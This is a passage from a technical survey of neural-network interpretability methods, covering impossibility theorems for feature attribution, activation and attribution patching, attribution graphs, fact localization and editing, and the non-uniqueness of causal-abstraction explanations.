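| $4x - 3x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $\min(1, 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\lvert 2x - 1 \rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $2x - 1$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The third function has a positive score although small changes to the input don't change its output, and the fourth scores zero although such changes do affect its output. The last two functions are identical wherever $x$ is above ½, but their scores are 0 and 2.

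People do draw such conclusions from scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem affects any sufficiently rich class of models. Their user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value. There are two candidate answers, $g_0$ and $g_1$, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the scores $\phi$ and rejects $g_0$ in favour of $g_1$ with some probability $h(\phi)$. Two numbers measure how well this works:

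$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \text{ behaves like } g_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \text{ behaves like } g_1} h(\phi(f))$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping $g_0$, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. The inf means that each is taken as its worst case over the models in the class. Both equal 1 for a perfect test. A test that ignores the attribution scores and rejects $g_0$ with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two sum to 1 whatever rejection probability it uses.

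The theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, with the output averaged over the reference inputs if there are several. The other is linearity: if the model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For every such method and every way of reading its scores,

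$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \leq 1$$

so no reading is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some reference values lie outside the range being studied. A black image or a training set usually provides such values. Second, the model class contains every model that matches $g_0$ or $g_1$ within that range and is piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function.

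For any behaviour $g$ and any score $s$, the proof constructs a model that ignores every feature except $j$. By linearity, the score of $j$ is the same as in a one-feature model, and by completeness, that score is the output at the input minus the average output over the references. Some references lie outside the range where the model must match $g$, so changing the slopes of the model's linear pieces there can make the score equal $s$ without changing the behaviour inside the range. In the example with reference 0 and input 1, the model equals $g$ between ½ and 1½ and follows a straight line from $g(½)$ at ½ to $g(1) - s$ at 0.

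We can build one model for $g_0$ and one for $g_1$ so that both get a score of zero. The features they ignore also score zero, so the two lists of scores are identical. The user must therefore reject $g_0$ with the same probability $h(0)$ in both cases. Specificity is at most $1 - h(0)$ and sensitivity at most $h(0)$, which gives the inequality.

The gradient avoids this failure because it does not depend on a reference. If one model's output rises with slope 1 at the input and another's falls with slope −1, their gradients differ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the change is. But in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model, so the user doesn't know in advance how far from the input the gradient can be trusted.

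### Experiments on trained networks

Training might never produce the awkward functions in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They used five tables of data, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and scored 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on the altered examples.

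One task was recourse, here meaning deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, as a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The user takes a high score as a reason to raise the feature. The other task was detecting whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, which matters if the feature is irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For this task, the user looks only at the size of the score.

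SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, its average over noisy copies of the input, and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on the images.

Part of the failure on recourse has a simpler cause than the theorem. For a linear model with weight $w$, both methods give the score $w(x - x')$, where $x'$ is the reference or the average of the references. If $w$ is 2 and $x'$ is 0, an input of 1 scores 2 and an input of −1 scores −2, even though raising the feature increases the output in both cases. One of the references for integrated gradients was the mean of each feature, so roughly half the scores would have had the wrong sign even in a linear model. With each feature's minimum as the reference, $x - x'$ is never negative, and integrated gradients generally did better with that reference.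 Dividing the score by $x - x'$ would remove this error. The results on tabular data are therefore good evidence against using the sign of a score to infer whether raising a feature raises the output, but weaker evidence that the scores contained no usable information.

This explanation doesn't work for integrated gradients on the images, where pixels run from 0 to 1 and a reference of zero is already the minimum. But the image test was very hard, since it concerned the effect of slightly changing a single pixel.

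### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. Specificity and sensitivity are defined by the least favourable model, so one pair of models with equal scores is enough to prove the theorem. It does not imply that scores are useless for a typical network.

Bilodeau and colleagues have one average-case result, on how often the score and the slope have opposite signs. Let $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be 1. If the references are −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ is above about 2.8, so they have opposite signs about 31% of the time. Failures therefore need not be rare even among very simple models, but the researchers chose the distribution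 of $a$, and training may favour other functions.

Linear models are outside the theorem, because there the score divided by $x - x'$ is exactly the slope. For models in between, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder that curvature adds to the gradient times the distance. With features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one extra continuity condition on the method, it is at most

$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

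where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of features and $L$ measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. The bound is zero for a linear model. For an image with 150,000 numbers it gives little assurance unless the curvature is tiny.

Bilodeau and colleagues note that limiting how steep a model can be does not avoid the theorem. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) looked for restrictions that do help. They call an explanation informative if learning it shrinks the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. They measure the size of a set by how well its functions can fit random labels.

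| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |

The gradient fails in the first case because changing a function only in a tiny region around the input can give it any slope there. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a guaranteed limit on how quickly it can change within a stated distance, provided the slopes are limited too. This fits with what Bilodeau and colleagues found. The gradient is correct at the input, but the user needs to know how far from the input it applies. The positive results are modest, since an explanation counts as informative if it shrinks the set at all.

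Even a linear model's scores can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose one feature, $x_1$, is a signal plus noise, a second, $x_2$, is the same noise alone, and the target is the signal. The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts the target perfectly by subtracting the noise, so $x_2$ gets a nonzero score although it has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods that give nonzero scores to such features. The score correctly reflects the model's use of $x_2$, but it doesn't mean that $x_2$ alone predicts the target.

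Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values from that range. If the output changes on 40% of the range, the probability that five tries all miss the change is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect with over 90% probability, assuming a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. For grammatical number, a direct test takes two runs, one with "boy" and one with "boys".

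### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Direct tests are practical only once there is a short list of things to test, and attribution can produce that list with little effort. Sundararajan and colleagues found a design flaw this way in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers suspected a problem and confirmed it by examining the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

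The best evidence for scores as a screening tool comes from internal units. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, worked with features from sparse autoencoders, like those that Tiwari and colleagues removed. Researchers often choose such features because their activity correlates with a behaviour, and then switch them off or amplify them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues instead score the planned edit itself. If $H$ is the activation, $F$ the output and $\Delta(H)$ the edit, the score is

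$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

This is the gradient times the change, averaged over prompts, and it takes one backward pass per prompt.

The researchers tested the scores on four pairs of language model and autoencoder, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When switching off a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the feature's activity and the output predicted the sign correctly in only 17% to 35%. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results, although the researchers picked this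 example afterwards as an illustration.

Correlations do badly here because an edit often moves the activation in a direction in which ordinary prompts hardly vary, so the data contain no information about how the output responds. The gradient supplies that information, but only for small edits, because the effect of a large edit also depends on how the gradient changes along the way. These results support gradient scores, but they don't show that SHAP or integrated gradients would work as well.

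Several recent projects treat scores as candidates and test them separately:

- Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used scores for autoencoder features to investigate misaligned answers from language models at OpenAI.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a graph of scores to propose groups of features that represent a concept. It then swaps one concept for another in the model and compares the effect with that of three matched random sets.
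- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes SHAP scores for autoencoder features as correlational. The study explains a probe's output with these scores, but tests them by editing the features and measuring the language model's behaviour.
- *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) recommends its scores for choosing which genes to study in the laboratory, and warns against treating them as definitive causal claims.

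Some false alarms are acceptable in a screen of this kind, because the later test will remove them. Missed candidates are more serious, because a researcher who tests only high-scoring words will never test a redundant pair that scored zero.

### Ranking correlated features

When features are correlated, the ranking can also depend on which model training happened to produce. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties of a ranking. It is faithful if it puts the feature with the higher score first, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it ranks every pair. (This is unrelated to the sense of "complete" in which scores sum to a total.) They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two models score some pair of features in opposite orders.

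The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say $j$. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for both models. But $k$ has the higher score in the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs.

The theorem assumes that the two models exist, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally good model, and training may arrive at either one depending on the random seed. Feature rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. In a lender's model, income might rank as the main reason for refusing a loan after one training run, and the ratio of debt to income might rank first after the next.

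Averaging scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but this method reports ties between interchangeable features. The quantitative predictions are less reliable than the theorem. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the formula for boosted decision trees predicts that the model will use the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with one split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. Lean verified that the formula follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions fit real trees poorly.

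*Signal or noise?* reports similar variation in neural networks. Networks trained on the same heart recordings with different seeds gave attribution maps with an average correlation of only 0.52. The study treats this as a conflict with the principle that equivalent models should get the same scores, but that principle applies only to networks that give the same output on every input, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. The networks may have relied on different parts of the recordings, in which case different maps could all be correct.

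The theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns the comparison of global rankings across retrained models, where a global ranking gives each feature one importance value for a whole model. The theorem does not limit what one can learn about a single network. If one network takes the verb's number from "boy" and another takes it from "holds", their rankings should differ.

### Interactions and the order of steps

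Scores for individual features can't describe a mechanism, even for one fixed network, because there are too few of them. With two features that are each on or off, a function has three values to specify besides its value at the reference. Let $f(0,0) = 0$ and define the interaction as what the two features do together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1)$$

The Shapley value of the first feature is then $f(1,0) + I/2$. A score of 0.5 could mean that the feature contributes 0.5 on its own with no interaction, nothing on its own with an interaction of 1, or 1 on its own with an interaction of −1. The last two cases are AND and OR, which is why they got equal scores. For ten words, there are 1,023 values to specify and only ten scores. Adding a score for each pair of words would distinguish the three cases, but would still miss interactions among three or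 more words.

A high score on a region, like the score on "boy", does not show which property of the region the network uses. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the waves in a heartbeat recording. The network could be using the wave's height, its shape or its timing relative to an earlier part of the beat.

Attribution scores reveal even less about the order of steps, because SHAP and integrated gradients give the same scores for networks that compute the same function, such as the two for OR. For example, one network might add three numbers as $(x_1 + x_2) + x_3$ and another as $x_1 + (x_2 + x_3)$. With a reference of zero, the scores are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for both. The scores would also be the same for the direct and indirect routes from "boy" to the verb, if the outputs always agree.

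Scoring internal units only partly solves this problem. For the inputs 1, 5 and 1, the unit that computes the first sum has a score of 6 in both networks, and the remaining input contributes 1. Changing the last input to 2 distinguishes the networks, because the unit's score stays at 6 in the first and rises to 7 in the second. The unit's response to a change in one input shows whether the two are connected, and a researcher can measure that response directly by changing the input and reading the unit's activation.

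## Replacing internal activations to find which parts carry an effect

Changing an input and reading a unit's activation shows whether the input affects the unit, but not whether the unit affects the output. In 2020, Vig and colleagues proposed causal mediation analysis to measure both effects together, because probing relates an activation to a property but not to the model's predictions, and behavioural tests don't relate the predictions to any component.

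The method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

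### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. Their output measure was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and they compared prompts such as these:

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (This uses the rounded ratios. The percentages in the table give about 93.8.)

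To split up this effect, let $y(a, b)$ be the ratio when the prompt contains the word $a$ and the mediator has the activation it would have if the prompt contained $b$. Then

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

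To measure the indirect effect of one attention head, researchers run the model on the "man" prompt, save what the head computes, and insert it into a run on the "nurse" prompt. They measure the direct effect by running the model on the "man" prompt with the head held at its "nurse" value. They then average each effect over many prompts.

The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. If the ratio rises only when the prompt and the mediator both change, as in a logical AND, both effects are zero. If either change alone is enough, as in a logical OR, each effect equals the total. For GPT-2's attention heads, the sum came close to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear.

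To study the heads, they used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect on the continuation passed through each head's attention weights from the pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, a few heads in the middle layers carried most of the effect. Changing ten heads together had as much effect as changing all 144, and six of those ten were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three strongest heads, one attended to the occupation that stereotypically matches the pronoun, one to the words after that occupation, and one to the other occupation. In a copy of the model with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

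For neurons, they used 2,873 prompts like the "nurse" one and changed activations at the profession word. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to produce the full effect, and more than half of these were in the word embedding or the first layer. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as editing the prompt, so neurons there are bound to have large effects, which makes their location less informative than it may seem.

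When Vig and colleagues changed each neuron separately, the effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another. Some of this difference may come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 5% independently of the others, their separate effects add up to 5, while their joint effect is $1.05^{100} - 1$, or about 130. Measured in log-odds, the effects of these neurons would add, so there would be no amplification. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other measures, so the ratio may not explain the whole difference.

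### How to run activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect in this way is a form of activation patching, and most later work uses that name. For the boy sentence, the procedure is:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in what you want to study, such as "The boy that holds the keys" and "The boys that holds the keys". They should have the same number of tokens so that positions match.
2. Choose the sites to test, for example the residual stream at every position after every layer.
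3. Choose a metric, such as the logit of "goes" minus the logit of "go".
4. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations.
5. For each site, run one input again with the activation from the other, and record how much the metric changes.
6. Repeat this with many pairs of sentences.

The second sentence is ungrammatical because changing "holds" as well would change two sources of number at once. Using "held" in both sentences would avoid this.

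In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the effect of a component $n$ is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric, $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the input that produces the behaviour, and $x^{\text{noise}}$ is the comparison input. This direction of replacement is known as noising. In denoising, the researcher starts from the comparison input and inserts an activation from the clean one, to see whether that restores the behaviour.

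The direction matters when components are redundant or depend on each other. Suppose two components both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the comparison input, and the output is either their OR or their AND. Replacing just one of them gives these changes:

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: start from (1, 1), set one to 0 | no change | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Denoising: start from (0, 0), set one to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | no change |

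Noising alone would miss both components in the OR case, as would denoising alone in the AND case. Running both finds the components in either case and shows how they combine, which neither integrated gradients nor Shapley values could show for these two functions.

Repeating the procedure across layers shows at which layers information moves. If the subject's number passes through "that" on its way to the gap, patching at "that" in some middle layers should change the verb. If the number goes directly to the gap, patching at "that" should not change the verb in any middle layer.

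### A model that counts objects

Patching and probing can give very different results, as a study of counting shows. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the black rectangles in an image. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, called the CLS token, which it uses to make its final prediction. The model had 12 layers and counted between 1 and 10 rectangles with 100% accuracy on test images.

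In the main experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A, so the correct counts were 2 and 1. Huang and Chang copied activations between the two runs in both directions, one layer at a time. They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens.

| Where they patched | Layers where patching changed the answer | Probe accuracy for the count |
|---|---|---|
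| Position of B, present in one image only | early | |
| Object A, present in both images | middle | above 90% only in the final layers |
| CLS token | final | above 90% from the middle layers |

The result for object A is the most surprising, because A looks the same in both images. In the middle layers, copying A's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. A's activation must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image by then, although the probes could not read the count from it accurately. In the final layers the probes could read the count accurately, but patching A no longer changed the answer.

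Some of this follows from the model's design. The model takes its answer from the CLS token, so nothing can read the object tokens after the last layer. But in an example with four objects, patching one object's token had already stopped affecting the answer by the tenth of the 12 layers. The token still held the information and attention could still have read it, but the model didn't use it.

The other half of the mismatch may arise because the probes missed information in the activations that the model used. Each probe looked for a linear code for the exact count and had only about 750 training examples, with 768 numbers in each. The token may have held something else, such as a signal that pushes the count upward. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into one where the rectangle was alone, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. This fits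 such a signal better than it fits a stored total, and a probe for the total would read the signal poorly.

The CLS token illustrates why a single patch can't show whether the model uses a piece of information. The middle-layer CLS token already held the count, but later layers were probably still adding information from the object tokens, which would overwrite the patched value. Patching the CLS and object tokens together would test this. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they present their account of how the count moves through the model as preliminary.

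### Estimating patches from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, that would mean 2.7 billion passes for the neurons of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x^{\text{clean}}}$$

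Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input for an internal unit, with the unit's activation on the comparison input as the reference. Unlike most attribution scores, it predicts the result of a particular experiment, which one can run to check it. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components by these estimates, then actually patching the highest-ranked ones. As with other screening scores, the main danger is that an important component gets a low estimate.

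The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching on the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so they explained about a quarter of the variation in the real effects. On average, they were about twice as large as the real effects.

One cause is saturated attention, where a head already puts nearly all its weight on one word. When only one score varies, the attention weight is a sigmoid function of that score. Suppose the score is 6 on the clean input and −2 on the comparison input. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts almost no change. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra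 forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and average the absolute values of the results.

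Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for a more general correction. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error of attribution patching is

$$I - \hat{I} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The first term takes one more backward pass to compute. Dividing its size by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 or above means that the estimate may have the wrong sign. The earlier function $4a - 3a^2$ has a slope of −2 at $a = 1$, so attribution patching predicts that changing $a$ from 1 to 0 will raise the output by 2. The output actually falls by 1. The second derivative is −6, so the correction is −3, and adding it to the estimate gives the correct change of −1. The reliability score is 3/2, high enough to warn the user that the sign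 might be wrong.

For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each one. The saturated attention weight shows why this is necessary:

| Method | Predicted change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.020 |
| Gradient with one correction | −0.098 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.920 |
| Actual change | −0.878 |

The curve is nearly flat around 6, so its second derivative is also tiny and the single correction is still far off. But the reliability score is about 4, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable.

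On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and hardly any from curvature at the patched component. Correcting with a neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The softmax fix is therefore useful for attention scores but can't correct the estimates in general.

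Correcting a few components may be enough. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined attribution with intervention on a larger scale. They trained a replacement for the MLP steps of a language model, made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they kept the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. Each active feature then depends linearly on the features before it, so attribution scores for the connections are exact within the replacement. An attribution graph shows the features that matter for one output, with these scores on the arrows between them.

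The researchers tested the scores by changing features in the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

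Anthropic's researchers also described several limitations. Fixing the attention weights means a graph can't show why a head attended to a particular word, which is often the most interesting part. The replacement reproduces the original activations imperfectly, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. Each graph covers only one prompt, and the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A successful intervention confirms only the part of the graph it tests.

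The Anthropic team that introduced attribution graphs has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating incidents of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The decision is about what is most useful now and doesn't show that the earlier graphs were wrong.

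### Backup components

The first objection to patching is that disabling a component can have almost no effect even if the model normally uses it. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name, and the model's preference for the correct name hardly fell.

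Later layers can also counteract a component when nothing has been disabled. Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of MLP neurons that attribution patching had missed. In one case, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect, so later layers had cancelled most of it.

Denoising can reveal redundant components, as in the OR example, and measuring the direct effect separately shows what a component contributes before others respond. Researchers can also patch several components together, but 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the components that remain after the top ones, which requires fewer runs. If none of these groups has much effect, a large missed effect is unlikely, although it is still possible if the effects of components within a group cancel out.

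### Activations outside the normal range

The second objection is that patching can put the model in a state that no input would produce. Setting a component to z或ero or to its average often gives it a value it never otherwise has. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using only activations from real prompts. Each patched activation is then realistic, but its combination with the model's other activations may not be. For example, after a patch, the activation at "boy" may reflect a plural subject while every other position still reflects a singular one. The dormant-pathway objection to interchanges along one direction is a special case of this problem.

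Interchanges along learned directions seem especially prone to changing where attention heads attend. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that whole-activation patching kept 0.90 of its effect when the researchers froze the attention weights, so it worked mostly by changing what the heads carried rather than where they attended. Interchanges along learned directions had an additional effect, which came largely from changed attention weights. For a head to attend strongly to a word whose attention weight is 0.001, that word's score has to rise by about $\log(1000)$, or 6.9. An optimiser looking for effective directions can find a change that large, even if swapping the whole activation between two ordinary prompts would not produce it.

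Replacing activations can put a network in an unusual state. The usual defense is that experiments have to do this to separate causes that normally occur together, just as a drug trial gives patients treatments they would not otherwise have had. But the more unusual the state, the less the result shows about the network's normal operation. It helps to use pairs of inputs that differ very little, and to check that the effect persists with other pairs and that the rest of the output stays sensible.

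### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, one would expect that place to be the best one for changing the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located 652 facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

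1. Run the model normally and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Restore the saved MLP activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP step to make the model state a false claim in place of a fact. For each fact, they compared how well the edit worked at a layer with how strongly causal tracing pointed to that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

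The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success on its own, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the difference between the last layer and the others probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. When editing works at almost every layer, there is also little variation left for tracing to explain.

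But the result doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

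In Hase and colleagues' view, causal tracing can still show which activations carry the fact when the model processes the prompt, but that is a different question from where to edit the model. A model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Many researchers had edited a component to confirm that they had found the right one. A successful edit is weak confirmation if edits elsewhere would have worked just as well, so researchers should also report the results of editing components that the method did not select.

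### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even if each patch is reliable, the results of a complete set of patches may fit more than one explanation. The strictest standard in common use for an explanation is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match its variables to parts of the network's activations so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Researchers test this with interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output is the same as the algorithm's.

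Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one explanation can pass such a test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is small enough to try every possibility. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For example,

$$(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND NOT } (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)$$

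$$(x_1 \text{ AND NOT } x_2) \text{ OR } (x_2 \text{ AND NOT } x_1)$$

give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers chose two such algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including perfect matches for both.

They also tried the reverse approach, which first finds a circuit (a part of the network that can do the task alone) and then interprets its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

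Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for the first approach and from 38 to 910,000 for the second. Training the network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations.

These figures probably overstate the problem for realistic tasks. XOR has only four inputs apart from the added noise, so there are few ways to tell two algorithms apart. The researchers also count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations, which may not matter to someone interested only in the algorithm. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten zeros and ones, so more varied inputs alone did not solve the problem. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in large language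 models needs to show why.

Allowing more flexible matches weakens the test further. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear mappings can match any network to any algorithm. On the task of choosing the right name, their mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy using language models with random weights that could not do the task. As with large probes, the mapping can do the computation itself. The network only has to keep different inputs distinct in its activations. A flexible enough mapping can then work out the algorithm's variable from an activation and find another activation that produces the required output.

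Distributed alignment search avoids the extreme case by permitting only rotations. Its results therefore depend on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly, just as usable information depends on the chosen class of probes. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of the result could come from the mapping alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two broader replies. The first is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two explanations both predict what the model will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either to control it, but this doesn't support the claim that the network works in one way and not the other. The second is to require more of an explanation. Full causal abstraction requires an account of all the network's states, including a causal reason for leaving a component out, whereas interchange accuracy tests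 only the parts that someone has matched to the explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not help much in their experiments, because simplicity could not single one out.

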